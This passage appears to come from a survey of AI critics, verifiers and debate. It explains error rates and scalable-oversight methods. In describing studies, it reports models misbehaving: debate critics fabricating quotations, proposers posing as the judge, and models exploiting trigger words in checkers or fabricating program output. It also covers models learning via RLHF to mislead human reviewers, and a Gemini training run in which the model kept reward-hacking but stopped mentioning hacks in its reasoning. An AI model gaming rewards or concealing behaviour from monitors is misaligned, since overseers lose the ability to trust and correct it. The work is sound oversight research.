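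### Debates about one piece of work

Elasky and colleagues do report the two errors separately in their own experiment. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

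The researchers report errors as shares of all answers, and they use "false positive" to mean that the judge accepted a wrong answer. Dividing the share of wrong answers accepted by the share of all answers that were wrong gives the approximate miss rate. Dividing the share of right answers rejected by the share that were right gives the approximate false alarm rate. Each cell below shows the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

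| Debaters and judge | Critic's own verdict | Judge sees only the answer | Judge also hears the proposer | Judge hears proposer and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 22%, 1% | 36%, 17% | 49%, 1% | 22%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 51%, 3% | 40%, 35% | 70%, 4% | 47%, 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 27%, 5% | 65%, 6% | 61%, 5% | 33%, 5% |
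| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b (code) | 53%, 4% | 40%, 5% | 42%, 7% | 42%, 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 37%, 16% | 32%, 21% | 38%, 16% | 43%, 12% |

In the puzzle results, the proposer and the critic offset each other's influence. Opus 4.5 on its own rejected 35% of the right answers. After hearing the proposer's explanation, it rejected almost none of them, but it also accepted 70% of the wrong answers, up from 40%. Adding the critic lowered that to 47% without bringing back the false alarms. For Gemini 3 Flash, the full debate reduced both kinds of error compared with seeing the answer alone.

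These critics were lenient, which makes sense given that they could agree with the proposer. In the first three pairings, the judge's error rates were close to the critic's. Debate therefore passed most of the critic's misses on to the judge. When a critic endorses a wrong answer, the judge sees two stronger models agree that it is right.

In the last two pairings, debate brought no overall benefit. Elasky and colleagues offer two reasons. The critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they had little to add. The judges also checked less often for themselves. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share that involved checking fell from 82% with the proposer alone to 31% with a critic present. Another AI model scored the transcripts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is large. In one case, a program gave the wrong output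 when its input was 0, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge wrote a table of test cases that wrongly assumed the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Five pairings are too few to establish when debate works in general. The benefit also depended on the judge's prompt, and a simpler one halved the gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair.

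### Do rebuttals help?

Rebuttals hardly mattered in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict on 94–99% of answers whether they saw the whole debate or only the opening statements. The worked example suggests that rebuttals improve a verdict mainly by refuting false objections. These critics objected to at most 5% of the right answers, so there were few false objections to refute.

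The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, heard a critic that raised more false alarms. The proposer's rebuttals lowered this judge's false alarm rate from about 17% to 12% but raised its miss rate from about 32% to 43%. Its d' stayed at 1.4, so the rebuttals made it more lenient but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, much as the persuasive defender did in the example. This shift doesn't show in the overall scores because the two changes roughly cancel out.

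Rebuttals also can't filter out a false objection if the judge doesn't check who is right. One critic in the puzzle experiment worked out the correct rule, then misread the proposer's grid and reported a 7 where there was a 6. The proposer quoted the row back, and the critic repeated its claim. Another critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic restated its faulty trace. A judge could have settled these disputes by checking the grid or tracing the program, but not by comparing how sure the two sides sounded.

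### What happens when the critic trains to win?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did give the critic an incentive to attack in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model played both proposer and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

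The critic's standard instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by late training it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic told to present the strongest case against every solution. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, which was useful to the judge, and to complain about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real. These complaints rarely won a majority of the votes, but they sometimes won a few, so the critic kept making them.

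In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The judge must therefore have rejected many correct solutions, unless the proposer had stopped solving problems altogether. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

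With the limit, debate worked better than training against the judge alone. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert remarks posing as the judge's or the critic's, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of correct verdict and both kinds of error into one number. It shows that the judge could still tell right solutions from wrong ones, but not whether its remaining mistakes were false alarms or misses.

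Rebuttals helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, with bold type and capitals for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it used the same emphatic style, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics and stayed reliable for longer. With the normal judge, rebuttals didn't help. These results are consistent with those of Elasky and colleagues if a rebuttal helps only when the critic makes spurious objections that the judge can't dismiss unaided.

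Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested rebuttals in 2026 without training any models. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the exchanges, and the researchers calculated how often the highest-scoring solutions were correct. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles. They lowered accuracy on formal proofs, although proposers won more often. This is consistent with proposers talking the judge out of valid objections, but the study didn't count false alarms and misses separately.

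The group also noticed that a critic's false alarms can lead the judge to miss a flaw. To save money, the researchers had switched off the critic's private reasoning, so it often announced several flaws and withdrew them before it settled on a real one. They report that by then the judge distrusted the critic and tended to reject the valid objection too.

Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to reward a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, rather than for attacking. The critic improved only slowly, although another version learned to recognise correct solutions well when it didn't have to persuade anyone. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from it. This training also needs an answer key, which is missing in the cases where debate is supposed to help.

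### What if nobody can find the flaw?

In the cases so far, the judge could in principle check whatever the debaters disagreed about. For a large piece of work, the hope is that the debaters will narrow the dispute until it is small enough to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large pull request. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single call to a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now has to check only which version the live system runs.

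Debate filters out errors only if the critic knows where to look for them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both sides knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

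Their recipe for making one starts from the answer the debater has to defend. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and supports the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues for this subclaim, then repeats the procedure many times. By the end, several of the subclaims are likely to be false, and together they support the wrong answer, but the debater doesn't know which ones are false and so can't reveal them.

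Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater uses a standard test, and a proof that the test works, to show that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent who always knew which one could use that knowledge to find the factors. The honest debater can therefore say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than running the test, but they found no similar clue in the physics arguments.

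The judge cannot simply demand more certainty. Suppose an argument has 30 steps that must all hold. If the judge is 99% sure of each one and the doubts are independent, the whole argument has about a 74% chance of being right. At 96% per step, the chance is 29%. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the two sides often disagreed by only a few percentage points on any single step, so the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

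An obfuscated argument and a long honest one therefore look almost the same to the judge. In both cases, the critic says a mistake is hidden somewhere, and every step that anyone checks turns out to be fine. A judge who accepts fewer of these arguments will miss fewer flaws in the dishonest ones but raise more false alarms about the honest ones, because the evidence doesn't distinguish the two.

### Prover-estimator debate

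Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing who has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, defends a claim, while the other, the estimator, doesn't need to find a flaw.

1. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

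If neither side can find a flaw in the other's position, the estimator wins, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by hiding an error where nobody can find it. The estimator can give the subclaims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover using a similar amount of computing power.

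This protection has a drawback for honest provers, who can count on winning only if their argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't much change whether the conclusion holds. The 30-step argument is unstable, since lowering each step from 99% to 96% makes a likely conclusion unlikely. A claim that rests on many overlapping tests can be stable, because it survives doubts about any one of them. If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the method rejects it. The method is designed to accept false alarms in order to avoid misses when it can't tell arguments apart.

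How serious this is depends on how many true claims lack a stable argument, which no experiment has measured. The original proof of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which a revision from July 2026 corrects. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by someone who doesn't work on debate, raises another difficulty with the 2025 version. One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, but the judge cannot verify that the pieces are independent. For example, ten tests written by the same model may all miss the same bug.

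### Eighty agents and one test

Debaters and judges can also share a mistaken assumption that argument won't expose, as when Agarwal's AI reviewers confirmed an OpenSSL flaw that didn't exist. In the final version of Agarwal's system, some agents argue that a flaw reported by a critic is real, while others, the attackers, defend the code by trying to disprove the claim. In the first round, the attackers see only the claim, so that the other side's reasoning can't influence them. In the second, one attacker gets a full synthesis of the case, another only the claim, and a third a selective summary.

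An earlier version used more than 80 agents to examine OpenSSL. The supposed flaw was a "padding oracle", a weakness in which a program reacts differently to encrypted messages depending on whether their filler bytes are correctly formatted. An attacker who can see the difference can send many altered messages and gradually work out the contents of a secret one. Agarwal writes in one place that all 80 or more agents endorsed the finding, and in another that the ten assigned to confirm it did so unanimously. Some of the agents that endorsed the finding had been told to argue against it.

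They had all assumed that correctly formatted filler meant the program had recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but when an attacker alters the message, the program recovers a wrong key and fails at a later check, so the attacker sees the same response as for badly formatted filler. A test of three cases exposed the mistake. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker could not have told them apart. Because of this failure, Agarwal made such tests compulsory.

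Concrete evidence also overturned the agents' unanimous rejection of the real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library. They had believed that an attacker would need to deliver a file of at least 174 megabytes. A person had to reopen the case, since the system has no step for reviving a finding that every agent has rejected. Another agent, instructed to look for ways to make the flaw more serious, then found that a file of 4.8 kilobytes was enough. Agarwal did not measure how many other real flaws the system discarded.

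## What happens when the critic's verdict trains or selects a model?

A verifier's verdict takes effect automatically, whereas an engineer who reads a review or a judge who hears a debate can overrule the critic. A program may keep generating answers until the verifier accepts one, or a training process may reward a model for every answer that passes. In both uses, misses usually do more harm than false alarms. The amount of harm depends largely on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that a model can learn.

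### Sampling until something passes

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs is correct. The verifier accepts correct outputs at rate t, which is one minus its false alarm rate, and wrong outputs at rate a, its miss rate. Of all outputs, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)a)

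These are the results for a model that is right 10% of the time.

| Correct outputs accepted (t) | Wrong outputs accepted (a) | Accepted outputs that are correct | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 7 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 80% | 9 |
| 45% | 5% | 50% | 11 |
| 100% | 5% | 69% | 7 |
| 90% | 0% | 100% | 11 |

Removing every false alarm raises the share of accepted outputs that are correct from 67% to only 69%, while halving the misses raises it to 80%. A false alarm mostly leads to extra attempts, since the model will produce another correct output. But false alarms lower the quality of what passes if the verifier rejects half of the correct outputs and still accepts as many wrong ones as before. A higher threshold helps only if it reduces the share of wrong outputs accepted by a larger proportion than the share of correct outputs accepted.

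If every attempt has the same chance of being right, the output that passes is 67% likely to be correct, no matter how many attempts came before it. More sampling only makes it more likely that something passes.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on the HumanEval and MBPP programming exercises. They used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to generate at least 200 programs for each HumanEval exercise and 50 for each MBPP exercise. The original tests served as the verifier, and the programs that passed were then checked against much more thorough tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Even with unlimited sampling, some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

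Extra attempts can make the accepted outputs worse, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose t is 90%, a is 5%, and a model solves half of its problems 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Problems with a correct output accepted | Problems with a wrong output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 4% | 73% |
| 5 | 47% | 14% | 39% |
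| Unlimited | 55% | 45% | 0% |

The share of accepted outputs that are correct falls from 86% with one attempt to 55% with unlimited attempts, because the later acceptances come mostly from hard problems, where nearly everything that passes is wrong. If a wrong output does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy here is to give up after four or five attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if sampling were free. When a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero. The models are old, and exercises with poor tests account for much of the effect, but the arithmetic still applies to any verifier that misses some errors.

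A verifier's miss rate also depends on whose work it checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass, because a stronger model can make far fewer errors to begin with. Suppose 90% of right outputs pass, whichever model wrote them. A weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong outputs pass, while a strong one is right 60% of the time and 15% of its wrong outputs pass. Then a third of the weak model's accepted outputs are wrong, against a tenth of the strong model's. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% from a stronger one. A developer who switches to a better model therefore can't assume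 that the verifier's old error rates still hold.

Adding more AI judges may not help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that a larger panel can accept more wrong outputs when its members share blind spots. If each judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 60% of the time and their votes are otherwise independent, a majority vote of eleven judges accepts it 75% of the time.

### Random errors mostly slow training

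In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers each question several times and the verifier gives every answer a 1 or a 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. The average reward is

pt + (1 − p)a = a + (t − a)p

Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 when the critic accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, and the critic accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability a. As long as t is larger than a, the model gets more reward on average by being right more often. Random errors, which are equally likely on every correct answer and equally likely on every wrong one, shrink the difference t − a without changing its sign. With a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a correct answer gets 0.7 more reward on average than a wrong one, whereas with an error-free critic it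 would get 1 more.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped test results, at different rates for correct and wrong programs. Each figure below is the average of five runs. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| Miss rate | False alarm rate | t − a | Problems solved after training |
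|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever the verifier passed correct programs more often than wrong ones, even when it rejected 70% of the correct programs. When wrong programs passed slightly more often than correct ones, the model lost nearly all of its ability. In theory, given enough training, a model trained with a noisy verifier should catch up with one trained with a perfect verifier. These runs all stopped after 1,410 steps, so models that learned more slowly finished with lower accuracy.

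Misses do more harm than false alarms in the two rows where t − a is 0.3. The formula that Rad and colleagues derive can explain why. The training method divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When 13% of the programs are correct, the strict verifier in the third row rewards about 4% of all programs and the lenient one in the fourth row about 74%. The standard deviations are roughly 0.19 and 0.44, so the same difference of 0.3 pushes the model more than twice as hard under the strict verifier. The formula predicts that random misses do more harm than random false alarms until half of the programs are correct, and less harm after that. No experiment has tested the prediction for models that are mostly succeeding.

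Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training tolerated considerable random error. They trained Qwen3 8B on Python exercises and reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the answer groups. The average score stayed within 1 point of error-free training when they reversed up to 20% of the groups, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the margins of error allow larger losses. At 40% it fell substantially. Reversing the results of individual answers did more damage, lowering two models' scores by 3 to 5 points at a rate of only 10%. Gupta and Joshi cite this work as advising developers to put precision first, but Plesner and colleagues caution in the current version that their test with unequal error rates can't settle that question.

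The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 training studies Gupta and Joshi count, 44 use a model from the Qwen family. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of its rewards, even though t − a was still 0.4. In another study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a maths benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. The theory predicts no gain from random rewards, because t equals a. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the model had already seen the benchmark, because it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

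### One blind spot is enough

The averages t and a do not show differences between kinds of wrong answer. If correct answers pass 60% of the time and one kind of wrong answer passes 90% of the time, training favours that kind of wrong answer, however rare it is at first.

A hypothetical verifier accepts 60% of correct answers, 90% of wrong answers with a particular feature, and 1% of all other wrong answers. In each round, a simple model of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

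| Round | Correct | Wrong, with the feature | Wrong, without it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 46% | 54% | 0% | 0.76 |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.90 |

At the start, this verifier has a false alarm rate of 40% and a miss rate of less than 3%, so it would look very strict to anyone who measured it then. Its strictness gives no protection, and its false alarms make matters worse, because the model would gain nothing from the feature if the verifier accepted 95% of the correct answers. Training also seems to be going well, since accuracy nearly doubles before it falls and the reward rises throughout.

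In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced similar results in real models. They trained small open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and built specific errors into the checker.

| Error built into the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that use a common way of formatting formulas | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
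| Accepts wrong answers that come close to the right one | Accuracy rises, then stalls |
| Accepts anything containing the word "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing the word "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

With an exact checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. The model could get around the false alarms by changing the format of its answers, and then received accurate rewards. It even learned to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected correct answers in English. False alarms that cover a whole area of work are more serious, because the checker then rejects every correct answer the model could give.

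The model opened its response with the trigger word "Certainly" and then still did the sum, mostly correctly. To include the other trigger word, "python", it wrote a program and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi add that the model did not exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small.

The miss rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the initial miss rate was very low. They also compared a checker that accepted slightly wrong answers on both sides of the right one with a checker that accepted them on one side only. Accuracy only stalled with the two-sided checker, even though it made more errors, but collapsed with the one-sided checker, presumably because that checker rewarded the model for drifting away from the right answer.

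### Which way do real training verifiers err?

The verifiers that developers actually use err in both directions. Gupta and Joshi collect these rates for answers to maths questions.

| Verifier | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that compare an answer with the reference | 10.4% | 0% |
| A language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

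Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Language models err more often by accepting wrong answers. AceMath is an exception, but its wrong answers were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to catch than real mistakes.

**False alarms** waste much training data. *TinyV* (2025), a study of rule-based maths checkers, found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by one such checker were correct. The study added a small language model that rechecks each rejected answer and can restore its reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the trained model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The added model can overturn rejections but not acceptances, so it cannot lower the miss rate and may raise it. The study did not report the size of any increase. A gain of under three points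 from correcting so many false alarms suggests that they had been slowing the model's learning rather than misdirecting it, which fits OpenAI's greater tolerance of over-sensitive critics in training.

**Misses** can be harmless, or they can ruin the trained model. Some AI judges approve any response that opens with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. When researchers used one of these judges as the reward, 94% of the trained model's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Plesner and colleagues had two AI judges predict whether programs would pass their tests, and used the predictions as the reward. The trained model's best score was 87.1% with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 70.4% with one of 4 billion, compared with 90.0% when the tests themselves provided the reward. They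 trained with each judge only once, and the judges differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as the number.

Misses did almost no damage in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered comparison of training on incomplete Python tests and training on repaired ones. The gaps in the tests raised the reward during training by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points, and the amount of reward going to wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps. Each test suite had its own gap, so no single trick worked on all of them. Many of the supposed misses were also doubtful, because inspection showed that only about half of the programs that failed the stricter tests were really wrong.

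Errors in the answer key lie between these extremes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. On those questions the correct answer fails and a common mistake passes, so t is below a. On questions with a correct key, the right answer is still rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy across five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. This need not contradict Plesner and colleagues, who drew new random errors each time the model saw a question. Such errors average out, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time.

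### Verifiers that steer agents

AI agents that browse websites, operate computers or control robots need verifiers too, and there is usually no answer key for whether an agent has finished its task. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested verifiers built from models that can read both images and text, covering more than 13 model families, at least 28 verifier setups and thousands of recorded attempts. The verifiers strongly tended to approve what the agent had done, which the study calls agreement bias. This resembles the agreeableness bias of critics that judged feedback to students. Letting the verifiers compute for longer did not remove the bias.

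If the verifier supervises the agent as it works, a miss ends the task by accepting a failed attempt, whereas a false alarm only makes the agent try again. If accepted attempts become training examples, the agent also learns from the missed failures as though they were successes.

In the study's remedy, the model first writes down, from its own general knowledge, what it would expect for the task, then judges the agent's attempt against that description. This raised failure detection by 25 points and overall accuracy by 14 points. Agents also completed more tasks with the improved verifiers, both when the verifier supervised them and when they trained on its verdicts. Higher accuracy alone would not have proved this benefit to agents, because a verifier can do well on a fixed set of recordings and still have a blind spot that an agent discovers in training.

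### Training against a critic changes its error rate

People also have blind spots, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) was an early demonstration that models can learn to exploit them. Its models, long since superseded, answered questions and wrote programs, and were trained on a reward meant to reflect human approval. Although the training changed only the models, it raised the reviewers' miss rate, as people accepted wrong answers more often afterwards.

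The researchers then repeated the training with a reward for correctness. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often marked themselves unsure. Training on correctness alone therefore left people unable to recognise some of the good answers, whereas training on approval had produced more misses.

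Google reported a related effect in October 2026 with a critic that reads a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to the reward instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

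| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model kept using hacks but had learned to stop mentioning them. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. A monitor that relied on the model's admissions would have missed about one hack in nine at the start of the run and more than one in three at the end.

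This was a small run, separate from any production model, and the report compares it with only one other run. In the other run, the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Penalising the reasoning therefore probably caused the change in the first run. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

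### Checking whether the reported flaws are real

Developers can also train the verifier itself. If they reward every correct verdict, they also reward those reached for the wrong reason, as when the hardware critics rejected buggy modules over legal code, so the verifier isn't trained to name the real flaw. If a second model uses the verifier's findings to revise its proof, an invented flaw may lead it to rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place.

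*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes and checks mathematical proofs. To stop the verifier from inventing issues, the researchers added meta-verification, a second check on whether the issues it reports are real. The researchers say that this largely reduced the number of invented issues. They then alternated between improving the verifier and using it to train the proof-writer, which learned to find and fix issues in its own proofs before submitting them. As the proofs became harder to check, they used more computing power for verification so that they could label new training examples without human help.

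Meta-verification checks the issues a verifier reports, so it mainly removes false alarms. If the verifier reports no issues in a flawed proof, the meta-verifier has nothing to check, and the proof-writer still receives the reward.

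## How can a one-sided critic be adjusted or corrected?

If a critic rejects too much sound work or accepts too much flawed work, its operator can move its threshold, which trades one error for the other, or improve its discrimination, which can reduce both. The length bonus in Force Sampling Beam Search mainly moved the threshold, as did asking two GPT models for the reason before the verdict. Moving the threshold takes little effort, so it is a sensible first step.

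### How sure should a critic be before it reports a flaw?

Trębacz and colleagues explain how OpenAI approached this with its Codex code reviewer. They want the benefit of each finding to exceed the trouble it causes, which they express as

value = P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

P is the chance that the finding is right, S is the cost that a correct finding saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the extra damage from a false alarm. V counts in both cases, because nobody knows whether the finding is right until someone has checked it. The critic should report a finding if its value is above zero. Collecting the terms that contain P gives P × (S + F) > V + F, so the rule is to report when

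P > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that V is 5 and F is 10, in minutes of an engineer's time or any other unit.

| Cost saved if the finding is right (S) | Report if P is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 100% |

With these costs, a suspected bug that would cost 100 is worth reporting even if such reports are wrong six times out of seven. One that would cost 20 is worth reporting only if it is more likely real than not. A finding that would save less than it costs to check isn't worth reporting even when it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about style, using the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

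The bar is the lowest chance of being right at which a finding is worth reporting. The average precision of the reports should therefore be well above it, so it is hard to judge a threshold by precision alone. If 60% of a critic's crash reports are right, the critic may still be withholding findings that have a 20% chance of being right and should be reported under the rule.

The rule also depends on a realistic value of P. The terse hardware critics gave near-certain confidence for verdicts that were often wrong, so their stated confidence would be useless as a value for P. An operator would need to estimate P from records of how often similar findings were right.

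OpenAI's team calls its chosen balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms an "opinionated guess." Users can change it with written instructions for a whole repository or a single package. In tests, these instructions ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. When told to share more, the reviewer found more real bugs but also made more spurious comments.

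### Why use one threshold for engineers and another for training?

OpenAI gave up some recall to gain precision in the reviewer that engineers use. Trębacz and colleagues argue that safeguards often fail because people find them slow or noisy and stop using them. In the formula, F should include that loss of trust. If every false alarm also makes engineers less likely to read the next finding, F might be 50 instead of 10, which raises the threshold for a bug that would cost 100 from 14% to 37%.

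In training, nobody reads the findings, so V is close to zero, and a false alarm mostly wastes computing. With V at 0 and F at 1, the threshold for the same bug falls to about 1%. This explains why OpenAI tolerates over-sensitive critics in training. A training critic can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one critic for both jobs, partly because a model that learns to satisfy the critic may produce overcautious or stylised work that frustrates users.

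The deployment figures suggest that engineers act on the Codex reviewer's comments. Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of them, and more than 80% of users' reactions to the comments are positive. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's cloud-based coding agent writes entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% on pull requests from people.

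These figures don't measure precision, and users who leave a reaction may not be typical. The adoption rates in Zhong and colleagues' study don't measure precision either. Open-source developers in that study adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions, far below the 52.7%, but the study counted only changes that moved the code towards the suggested replacement.

### What if the worst misses are invisible?

The main objection to the cost formula is that an operator sees V and F every day but rarely sees S. Engineers complain about a false alarm within minutes, but a security hole that the critic didn't report may not be discovered for years, if ever.

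Suppose that 99 out of 100 real bugs of some type would cost 20 each and the other would cost 10,000. The average saving is then about 120, which puts the bar at 12%. But a team that has seen 50 of these bugs has a 61% chance of never having seen the expensive kind. In that case it would set S at 20 and the bar at 50%, and its critic would withhold many findings worth reporting. The team would also struggle to notice the mistake, because a bug that the critic withholds doesn't appear in the team's records until it causes trouble.

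OpenAI's test of recall contains only issues that people had already found, so it can't measure how many bugs both people and the reviewer miss. A better indicator is how often merged code later needs a bug fix. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen fewer such cases but give no number. They also call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

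An operator can measure part of what a critic misses by running it at a very low threshold on a random sample of changes and having people check every report. This reveals real bugs that the usual threshold filters out, but not those the critic can't detect at any threshold.

### Setting a limit on one kind of error

When nobody can say how bad each kind of mistake is, an operator can instead cap one error rate and minimize the other. This approach goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI-generated mathematics, where correct solutions are rare and experts have little time to read them. Rejecting a correct solution could lose a discovery, so the paper caps the critic's false alarm rate, for example at 5%, and looks for the highest hit rate within that limit.

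The benefit is less reading. For each correct solution that gets past the critic, the average number of solutions an expert has to read is

1 + (1 − p) × m / (p × (1 − f))

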